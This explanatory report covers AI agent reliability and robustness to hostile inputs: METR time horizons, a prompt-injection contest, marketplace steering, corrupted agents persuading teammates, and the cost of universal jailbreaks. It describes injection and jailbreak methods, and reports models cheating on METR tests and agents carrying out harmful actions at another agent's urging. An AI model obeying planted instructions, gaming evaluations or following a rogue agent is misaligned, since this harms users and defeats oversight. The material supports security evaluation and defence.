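The tracker shows this pattern. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. An agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest consistency, 0.55, and one with 79.0% accuracy has the highest, 0.87. The least accurate agent is consistent mainly because it usually fails, so someone who compared only that agent with the most consistent one might wrongly conclude that consistency had hardly improved.

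One way to correct for this is to rescale each agent's score so that the lowest score possible at its accuracy becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. On this adjusted scale, the three least accurate agents score between 0.61 and 0.64 and the four most accurate between 0.71 and 0.80. The adjustment is rough because it uses overall averages, but it suggests that the best agents have become somewhat more consistent, which the raw scores partly hide. The effect of accuracy on the lowest possible score may also partly explain the finding that small models are as consistent as large ones, though it can't explain differences in the order of their actions.

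The table's comparison of the two agents is fair. Their accuracies, 27.6% and 74.6%, happen to be almost equally far from 50%, so the formula gives neither agent much of an advantage.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and finds the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. This length, called the 50% *time horizon*, measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon. If reliability lagged behind capability, the 80% horizon should grow more slowly than the 50% one.

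METR gets both from a single curve, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives a length of $h / 4^{1/\beta}$, so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the steepness of the curve.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons and followed a similar trend. The ratio was about the same for later models that year, according to figures that tdko posted on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6. For GPT-5, the horizons were 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5.

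A constant ratio supports the coupling claim, because both horizons then double at the same pace, with the 80% horizon lagging behind. The published version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. At that pace, a ratio of five means the 80% horizon reaches a given task length about 16 months after the 50% horizon does. The paper attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better ability to adapt to mistakes, which suggests that reliability is part of capability on these tasks.

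It is hard to tell whether the ratio has changed since then. By early 2026, some people who follow METR's data thought the two horizons were diverging. This could reflect a real loss of reliability relative to capability, but it could also result from how the curve is fitted. If a model improves only on long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's estimated 80% horizon even though it has become no worse at short tasks.

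Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability can produce a large jump in the horizon within that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 fall inside this range and their 50% horizons fall outside it, so the ratio between each model's two horizons is less informative than it looks.

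The tests also can't measure the newest models reliably. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on this set of tasks unreliable. Cheating adds to the uncertainty: when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, and its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error in the human times would change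 the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker on tasks that required judgement. When models had to design new evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

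Individual models are also more consistent on METR's tasks than the term "50% horizon" might suggest. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks with the same result every time score 1 for outcome consistency, so GPT-5's average on these tasks is at least about 0.67, comparable with the scores of many agents in the Princeton study.

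### Shorter tasks in real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much of the work inside an AI company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with what METR's trend would predict for models of the same capability. At 80% success, the predicted task length was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times the length observed at Google. A separate comparison, which used a projected frontier horizon of 26.7 hours, implies observed lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

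OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, this result and the 12-minute figure together put the task length at which agents succeed half the time at about two hours. That would be about ten times the 12-minute length, twice the ratio that METR found in 2025.

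This is a rough estimate, but it fits the Princeton team's argument that agents are less dependable in open-ended work than their best results suggest. A less worrying explanation is that some of the tasks people give agents may be impossible or too vague to complete. If a tenth of short tasks were like this, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% length would shrink far more than its 50% length. Naam's predictions are also based on task lengths converted from scores on Epoch AI's index, because METR hasn't measured most of these models directly.

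### How many nines are enough

In *New Paper*, an essay on the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they could be wrong. They acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they settled on the list before running the experiments. Two of their other concerns are relevant to whether the lag will matter for long.

Reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent and can be certain of every answer without being overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but say that current agents are far from that point, and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve. They think unpredictable errors will remain a problem for agents that work alone in high-stakes settings until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents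 based on language models are on course to get there.

If a shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, it makes ten mistakes a day at 99% accuracy, one a day at 99.9%, and one every hundred days at 99.999%. The shop could probably tolerate ten small mistakes a day if it knew which refunds to check. Otherwise, it must check all 1,000 or accept the losses. Better discrimination, meaning the agent's confidence more reliably separates its correct decisions from its mistakes, could therefore be worth as much to the shop as raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%.

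The other concern is that reliability may be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if their trend continued in a straight line, agents would be 100% reliable within about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. Going from 90% to 99% would then take about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%.

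The two agents in the earlier table show how much depends on this assumption. If they were released two years apart, reliability rose by 0.055 a year, from 0.76 to 0.87, and at that rate it would reach 1 in a little over two more years. If unreliability instead keeps falling by 46% every two years, reliability will take about eight years to reach 0.99 and sixteen to reach 0.999. The scores to date are not enough to tell which projection is better, but the proportional one is more plausible, since a straight line soon predicts scores above 1.

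METR's data give a more optimistic version of the same idea. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons. By its formula, each doubling then cuts the failure rate on a fixed short task by the same proportion. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, a tenfold cut takes just under four doublings. That is about 27 months at one doubling every seven months, or 15 months at the four-month pace that Newsroom America reports for METR's earlier plot. If the ratio is ten, as OpenAI's internal figures suggest, a tenfold cut takes five and a half doublings.

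Current agents would still be far from reliable on long tasks. By the formula, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success and a ratio of five would have a horizon of about three and a half minutes at 99% and 14 seconds at 99.9%. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could change the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would appear to have no 99% horizon.

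It would also be hard to tell whether an agent had reached the goal. Five attempts at each of GAIA's 165 tasks make 825 attempts. If all of them succeeded and were independent, one could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.36%, which isn't enough to establish three nines. Establishing five nines would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent, so even more would be needed.

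Engineers in other fields often reach such levels by combining components that fail independently. If two agents each make a mistake in 1% of cases, independently of each other, and a refund goes wrong only when both do, the failure rate should be 0.01%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) warns against this calculation for AI, citing experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together. A second copy of the shop's agent might approve the same wrong refund for the same reason. A different model or a human would be a better check, but a human can review only a small share of the work unless the agent can identify which of its answers are doubtful.

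## AI agents facing misleading or hostile inputs

The agents in the Princeton study worked for honest customers and faced nothing worse than badly typed requests and failing tools. Agents also read text from parties whose aims differ from the user's, such as a fraudster who hides an instruction in a receipt or a marketplace that earns more when the agent buys a sponsored product. Studies from 2025 and 2026 reach different conclusions about whether more capable agents resist such inputs better, partly because they test different inputs and measure the damage differently.

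### The 2025 competition

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI held a public contest to break AI agents, with sponsorship from AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models from eight developers, without knowing which model they faced. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools, a set of rules and something it must not do. One agent, a medical clerk, could open the records of 100 patients but was allowed to discuss only the current user's. Another sold insulin and was not allowed to charge more than the legal maximum price.

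Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The average success rate per session was higher, at 12.7%, presumably because a session could include several attempts. Every model repeatedly engaged in every kind of forbidden behaviour.

Participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they attacked as the agent's user, and in 27.1% when they planted instructions in material the agent would read, as the fraudster did with the receipt. When the goal was a forbidden action rather than a leak or a harmful text, the rates were 4.2% for attacks as the user and 36.8% for planted instructions.

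Gray Swan kept 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark called ART and ran it on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. Attacks that worked against the more robust models tended to work against the less robust ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack template, with only the harmful task changed, worked for 45% to 58% of the forbidden behaviours on three of Google's Gemini models and for 33% on two models from other developers. A company that uses a second model to check its agent should therefore probably choose one from a different developer.

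### What an R² of 0.097 means

The competition paper compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with how often attacks developed on other models succeeded against it. Attacks succeeded somewhat less often against the more capable models. The paper calls this negative correlation "non-negligible" but concludes that capability and robustness have little or no consistent link, because models of similar capability could differ so much in robustness. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable, but attacks succeeded far more often against one than the other. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

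AISI later put a number on this comparison, an *R²* of 0.097. In other words, a straight line through the points accounts for 9.7% of the variation in robustness between models. The square root of *R²* gives the size of the correlation, 0.31, so a model one standard deviation above average on GPQA should be about 0.31 standard deviations above average in robustness. The typical error of that prediction, relative to the error from guessing the average for every model, is

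$$\sqrt{1 - R^2} = \sqrt{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.95$$

Knowing a model's GPQA score therefore makes a guess about its robustness only 5% more accurate.

Both of the paper's statements fit these data points. More capable models tend to be better protected, but the points are scattered widely around the trend line. For a shop choosing between two models, the scatter matters more than the trend, and AISI is right that better capability doesn't reliably bring better protection. AISI thinks the strength of a model's defences depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

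The slope matters more for the question of whether robustness rises with capability at all, but there are too few models to measure it well. If the comparison covered all 19 models on the benchmark, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between capability and attack success is −0.67 to +0.17. That range is consistent with capability improving robustness fairly strongly or reducing it slightly, so the 0.097 figure does not prove that the two are unrelated.

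The contest's raw success rates are also inconclusive. For example, OpenAI's o3 was added late, when participants had already had weeks to practise, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, according to the paper.

### Wrong instructions that nobody planted

An agent can also be misled by accident. A shop might leave last year's refund policy in the agent's files, or describe one of its tools incorrectly. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on such faults. They used 50 benchmark tasks, 25 from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work across many software applications. In each test they altered the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier conversations or the tool descriptions by removing something needed, adding something irrelevant or inserting an error. They checked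 that the task could still be done.

Every model did worse on both benchmarks. The average loss was 21.8% of the original score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon.

Agents seldom noticed that anything was wrong. Xu and colleagues examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the original task but failed the altered one. The model never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong in 27 cases, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that someone had changed its inputs. Most often it accepted a wrong value and carried it through to the answer. Faults that were harder to notice also did more harm. With another model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5. An agent soon finds out that a tool is missing, but a false description causes no error message.

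To compare models, Xu and colleagues divided each model's loss by its score on the unaltered tasks. This *relative loss* is 1 minus the ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use. Without the division, a weak model can look robust because its score has little room to fall. On Toolathlon, for example, Qwen3.8-Max fell from 12.0% to 7.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 34.0% to 29.7%. These losses are similar in points (4.9 and 4.3), but Qwen3.8-Max lost 41% of its successes and GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 13%.

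Xu and colleagues found that more capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. Robustness can also be measured in other ways from their published scores. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the models' scores on Artificial Analysis' general capability index.

| What counts as more robust | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller relative loss | 0.30 | 0.36 |
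| Smaller loss in points | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Higher score on the altered tasks | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The correlation in the last row is highest because it includes ordinary skill, which the other rows are meant to exclude. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and none of these does. Still, the correlation in the first row is about the same size as the competition's 0.31 and points in the same direction, even though this study used different models and tasks and had no attackers. The most natural reading of both studies is that capability helps slightly.

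The capability index is little help in choosing a robust model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, but Pro lost 4.4% of its APEX-Agents score and Flash lost 46.6%. Robustness on APEX-Agents also did not predict robustness on Toolathlon. GLM-5.2 lost less than its predecessor on APEX-Agents but more than twice as much on Toolathlon. Some of this variation is surely noise, since Qwen3.8-Max's original Toolathlon score of 12% was three tasks out of 25.

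### Marketplaces that steer the buyer

Some environments mislead an agent while working as their owners intended. A marketplace may put sponsored products first, mention a compulsory fee only at checkout, or announce that stock is running out. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces with eight such methods of steering. They asked agents to buy products, and in each task a single product best fit the instructions. Each task had a matched control with the same products and prices but no steering.

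Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs and 17.3% of steered runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, even at low reasoning effort, but its rate still fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

Resistance to steering did improve with capability. The following results come from 20 tasks in the general-retail marketplace, with all eight methods switched on:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Bought the best product |
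|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | Low | At or near 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 90.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product every time in the control, even at low effort, so at high effort it had closed most of the gap. This is the clearest case so far of an agent becoming harder to mislead from one generation to the next. Extra reasoning helped here, whereas it made little difference in the competition.

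But these marketplaces offered only about 70 products for each task. Li and colleagues then gave the same model, again at high effort, a catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. It found the best product in 90.0% of control runs but in none of the 50 steered runs, where it always stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable. Stopping early is a sensible way to save time in an ordinary shop, but it lets whoever arranges the first page decide what the agent buys.

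Greater visibility explained only part of a sponsored product's advantage. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored position in the smaller marketplace, agents looked at it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and purchases rose from 0 to 48.

Li and colleagues wrote a procedure that made the agent settle what the user wanted before browsing and check its choice before paying. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the large steered catalogue from 0% to 80%. With the same procedure, the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% in the ordinary steered marketplace, and 22.9% after further training on examples of how to follow it. Greater capability alone didn't protect GPT-5.6 Sol from steering, but it let the model use a defence well that a weaker model could hardly follow.

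### Agents that persuade other agents

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) found in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* that more capable models were more likely to carry out harmful actions when a corrupted agent urged them to. They built five teams of agents for jobs such as booking travel and writing software, then corrupted one member of a team. This agent kept doing its normal job while trying to persuade the others to carry out one of 238 harmful actions, such as messaging someone to ask for their credit card details. It succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Prompt injections also worked, but much less well.

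Part of this trend may come from the scoring, which counted an attack as a success only if the team took the harmful action. A weak agent that agreed to send the message but then used the messaging tool incorrectly would have counted as safe. It would help to know how often each team could carry out the same actions when openly told to. Dividing the attack success rate by that rate would adjust for the team's ability, as Xu and colleagues' relative loss does for useful actions.

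When a whole team of agents runs on one model, upgrading the model may make a corrupt agent more persuasive as well as making the others more discerning. Panfilov and colleagues' results on jailbreaks suggest that two such improvements can cancel out. Even if the trend only reflects competence, it is a real danger to the user, who loses the money whether the agent was gullible or just efficient. Nöther and colleagues found an effective defence, a monitor that reads the messages between agents.

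### Why the studies disagree

Whether more capable agents resist manipulation better depends a good deal on the kind of manipulation. An agent in a marketplace designed to steer its choices already knows what the user wants but fails because it stops searching too soon, so a model that searches and reasons for longer has an obvious advantage. An agent given a false tool description has to doubt it without any reason to. An agent that reads a planted instruction has to decide whose instructions to follow, and skill at graduate-level science may not help much with that.

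The choice of models also matters. Li and colleagues' trend follows OpenAI's models from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.6 Sol (2026). Xu and colleagues compared ten recent models from seven developers, and the competition compared models from eight developers that were available at about the same time. Differences between developers can easily hide a trend when the models span a narrow range of capability. However, OpenAI's safety training also changed between 2024 and 2026, and Li and colleagues' trend can't show how much of the improvement came from that change.

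Finally, the studies differ in how they account for ordinary skill. Li and colleagues report plain success rates by generation, so an older model that couldn't find the best product even in a neutral shop would also score zero under steering. Their main experiment avoids this problem by including controls. GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort kept 59% of its control performance under steering in that experiment, while the five families together kept 22%. This supports their view that resistance is improving with capability but lags behind the ability to do the same task undisturbed.

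### Developers' own figures

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The results depend heavily on where the agent is working, so a company whose agent reads web pages learns little from a test on code. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks in a coding environment succeeded 0% of the time, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards.

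Later models have mostly done better. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, got the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, according to Anthropic's system card. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the same card that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 more robust than Sonnet 4.6, especially against prompt injection.

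The largest improvement came with Claude Mythos Preview. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the model's results on the ART benchmark, gives an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6. But the benchmark grew out of a 2025 contest, and if its attacks have changed little since then, it is close to a static test. Nasr and colleagues' results against published defences suggest that the rate could be much higher for an attacker who devises new attacks.

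TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 seldom failed when injections arrived directly in the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. The competition results showed the same pattern.

Progress on injection doesn't always extend to other ways of misleading a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark, but also reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A fraudster who fails with a doctored receipt might therefore try claiming to be the shop's manager. The outside red-team study mentioned earlier found that its own attacks succeeded three times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

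### What happens after many attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. On the ART benchmark, a single attack made 2025 models break their rules for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours. With ten attacks, the figure approached 100% for most models.

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted attacks for longer when using a graphical interface, but VentureBeat reports that the attack success rate still rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. With extra safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

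How quickly such a rate climbs depends on how evenly the weakness is spread. Suppose there are *n* scenarios, and each attempt in scenario *i* has an independent chance $p_i$ of success. The share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within *k* attempts is then, on average,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^{k}\Big]$$

If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in 86% of scenarios, and at least one of 200 in practically all. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the scenarios differed greatly. In some, an attempt succeeded almost immediately, while about a fifth withstood all 200. The average success rate for a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to any particular scenario, and a buyer also needs the rates after repeated attempts.

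Those figures may rest on only 14 scenarios, since the two rates after 200 attempts, 78.6% and 57.1%, match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If so, the safeguards changed the outcome in just three scenarios.

Low success rates also add up over repeated attempts. If Fable 5's 0.41% were the chance of success for every attempt in every scenario, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed 56% of the time. If the weakness were instead concentrated in a few scenarios, most users would be safer than this, but anyone whose work resembled those scenarios would be much less safe. A shop can limit attempts by freezing an account after its second suspicious receipt. But the fraudster can open other accounts or practise on someone else's agent, and in the competition, attacks that worked on one model often worked on another.

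## Safeguards against misuse: the time and money needed to break them

Someone who wants a language model's help with a weapon needs only one good jailbreak. If it is universal, he can reuse it for every later question and share it with others. For this reason, researchers who test safeguards against misuse increasingly measure how much time or money it takes to find such a jailbreak, as well as how often attacks succeed.

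### Why effort can tell more than a success rate

Suppose an attacker is equally likely to find a universal jailbreak in any hour of searching, and needs *T* hours on average. His chance of finding one within *t* hours is

$$1 - e^{-t/T}$$

If *T* is ten minutes, an attacker will almost certainly succeed within an hour. If *T* is seven hours, his chance in the first hour is 13%. Over a 40-hour week, his chance is above 99% in both cases, so a test with that budget would not reveal the large difference between the two systems.

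Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the time and money needed for their adaptive attacks on published defences. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power and tested only whether each defence could hold, because a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day isn't secure in the way a good cipher is. In their tests of two defences that add protective wording to the model's input, for example, standard static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. This method is good for exposing weak defences, but it can't show whether a defence that lasts seven hours is better than one that lasts ten minutes.

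Models can also rank differently by attack success rate than by the effort an attack takes. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models with an automated attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, using 100 harmful requests per model. The table shows five of the models. Its query counts include queries to the models that wrote and judged the attacks.

| Model | Parameters | Attack success | Queries | Queries per success |
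|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 100% | 893 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 100% | 1,392 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 97% | 4,170 | 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 42% | 8,658 | 206 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 billion | 78% | 24,456 | 314 |

Of the ten models, attacks succeeded least often against Kimi K2 Thinking, but each success against GPT-OSS 20B took about 50% more queries than one against Kimi. Model size had little correlation with attack success in this sample (rank correlation −0.12), though with so few models a moderately strong link in either direction is still possible.

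Effort is an imperfect measure too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's tests, Xander Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The time needed depends on what the testers already know, and it drops to minutes once somebody publishes a working attack.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

In December 2025, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart by having its experts try to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The older system took them 10 minutes, because they could use a vulnerability that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, because they had to develop a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well, so comparing only their success rates would have missed the improvement.

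AISI attributes improvements like this to extra layers of protection, including new kinds of safety training, monitors that check conversations as they happen, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Two systems are too few to establish a trend. AISI doesn't name them, and if they came from different developers, part of the 40-fold difference may be due to the developer rather than the six months between the two systems. Davies says his team needed between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break the safeguards of recent models from different developers.

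Some later jailbreaks also took hours to develop. In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. According to the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

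Safeguards against cyber misuse have probably improved a great deal. They took six hours to break in 2026, whereas Davies reported that safeguards outside biology had typically taken about ten minutes. Biology safeguards had already taken seven hours to break in 2025.

Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such an attack mainly requires computing power.

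### Uneven protection

A model can be much harder to jailbreak for some purposes than for others. Davies says his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. One reason is that a developer may build a monitor for biology alone. AISI adds that developers can more easily block subjects with few legitimate uses, because this hinders fewer honest users. Safeguards can also miss requests within a protected subject, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

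Open-weight models are the hardest to protect, because anyone can download and alter them. A user can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitors, and the developer can't repair a copy already on someone else's computer. AISI could break these models' safeguards about as quickly as those of the least-defended closed models.

Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. When AISI tested this in October 2026 on open-weight protein models, it found that the method was effective and selective, but might not last if someone trained the model further.

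Safeguards on closed models mostly delay misuse. AISI found in 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may have to wait only about half a year for a downloadable model with similar skills. Defenders can use that time to fix vulnerable software, but making the closed model harder to jailbreak won't lengthen the delay.

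### What a universal jailbreak costs

In July 2026, Gleave's organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking the safeguards on four leading models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They generated 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

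Timm and colleagues tested each attack on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first tried it on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

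| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500.

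The dollar figures need some care. The two low ones are averages, the cost of the random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find his first one. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and tests the promising ones on 103 in all, to be sure that they are reliable. His expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = c \times \big[8 + 95s\big] \times \frac{1}{w} \times r$$

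where *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of candidates that pass the quick test, *w* is the share that pass both tests, and *r* is a correction for working attacks that are near-copies of each other. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the quick test, 2% pass both, and there are no near-copies. The attacker will make 17.5 attempts per candidate, go through 50 candidates, and spend about $44.

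The choice of method greatly affects the estimated cost. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, which appears to be the simpler kind of average. The estimated cost of a first jailbreak there is $206. The models rank in the same order under both methods.

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work, and $14,000 is what an attacker would expect to pay for a successful attack at that rate. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same bound in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The bound therefore can't be used to tell which of these defences is stronger, or by how much.

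The result also applies only to attacks like those tested. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which can be especially effective against well-defended models but cost more to run. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore withstand all 1,500 attacks even though AISI's experts had repeatedly jailbroken GPT-5.6 before its launch.

The grading may make the biology result look better than it is. Timm and colleagues used language models to decide whether each answer gave real help, then checked 600 of these decisions by hand. In biology, the models had missed a third of the real successes. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Some jailbreaks still passed that threshold, since the expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

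From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks fell to zero in biology but stayed the same or rose in the other four domains.

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra, after new training aimed at robustness, refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol held up far better against FAR.AI's attacks than its 59% refusal rate would suggest, perhaps because the filters around the model blocked much of what the model itself would have answered.

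### A newer model that gave way more often

Progress can also reverse from one release to the next. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study mentioned earlier, found that attack success rose from 2.72% on Claude Fable 5 to 8.19% on Fable 5.1. The study tested both models and the older Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests and two kinds of attack. In the iterative search, another language model kept rewriting a request after each refusal. In the persuasion attack, it reworded the request once, without seeing the target's response. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

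A model can lower its attack success rate by replying to fewer of these requests, or by giving harmful content in fewer of its replies:

$$\text{attack success} = P(\text{reply}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{reply})$$

Franco reports the overall success rate and the success rate among replies. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of attempts that drew a reply.

| Attack | Model | Drew a reply | Harmful, among replies | Harmful, among all attempts |
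|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative search | Opus 4.8 | 84% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
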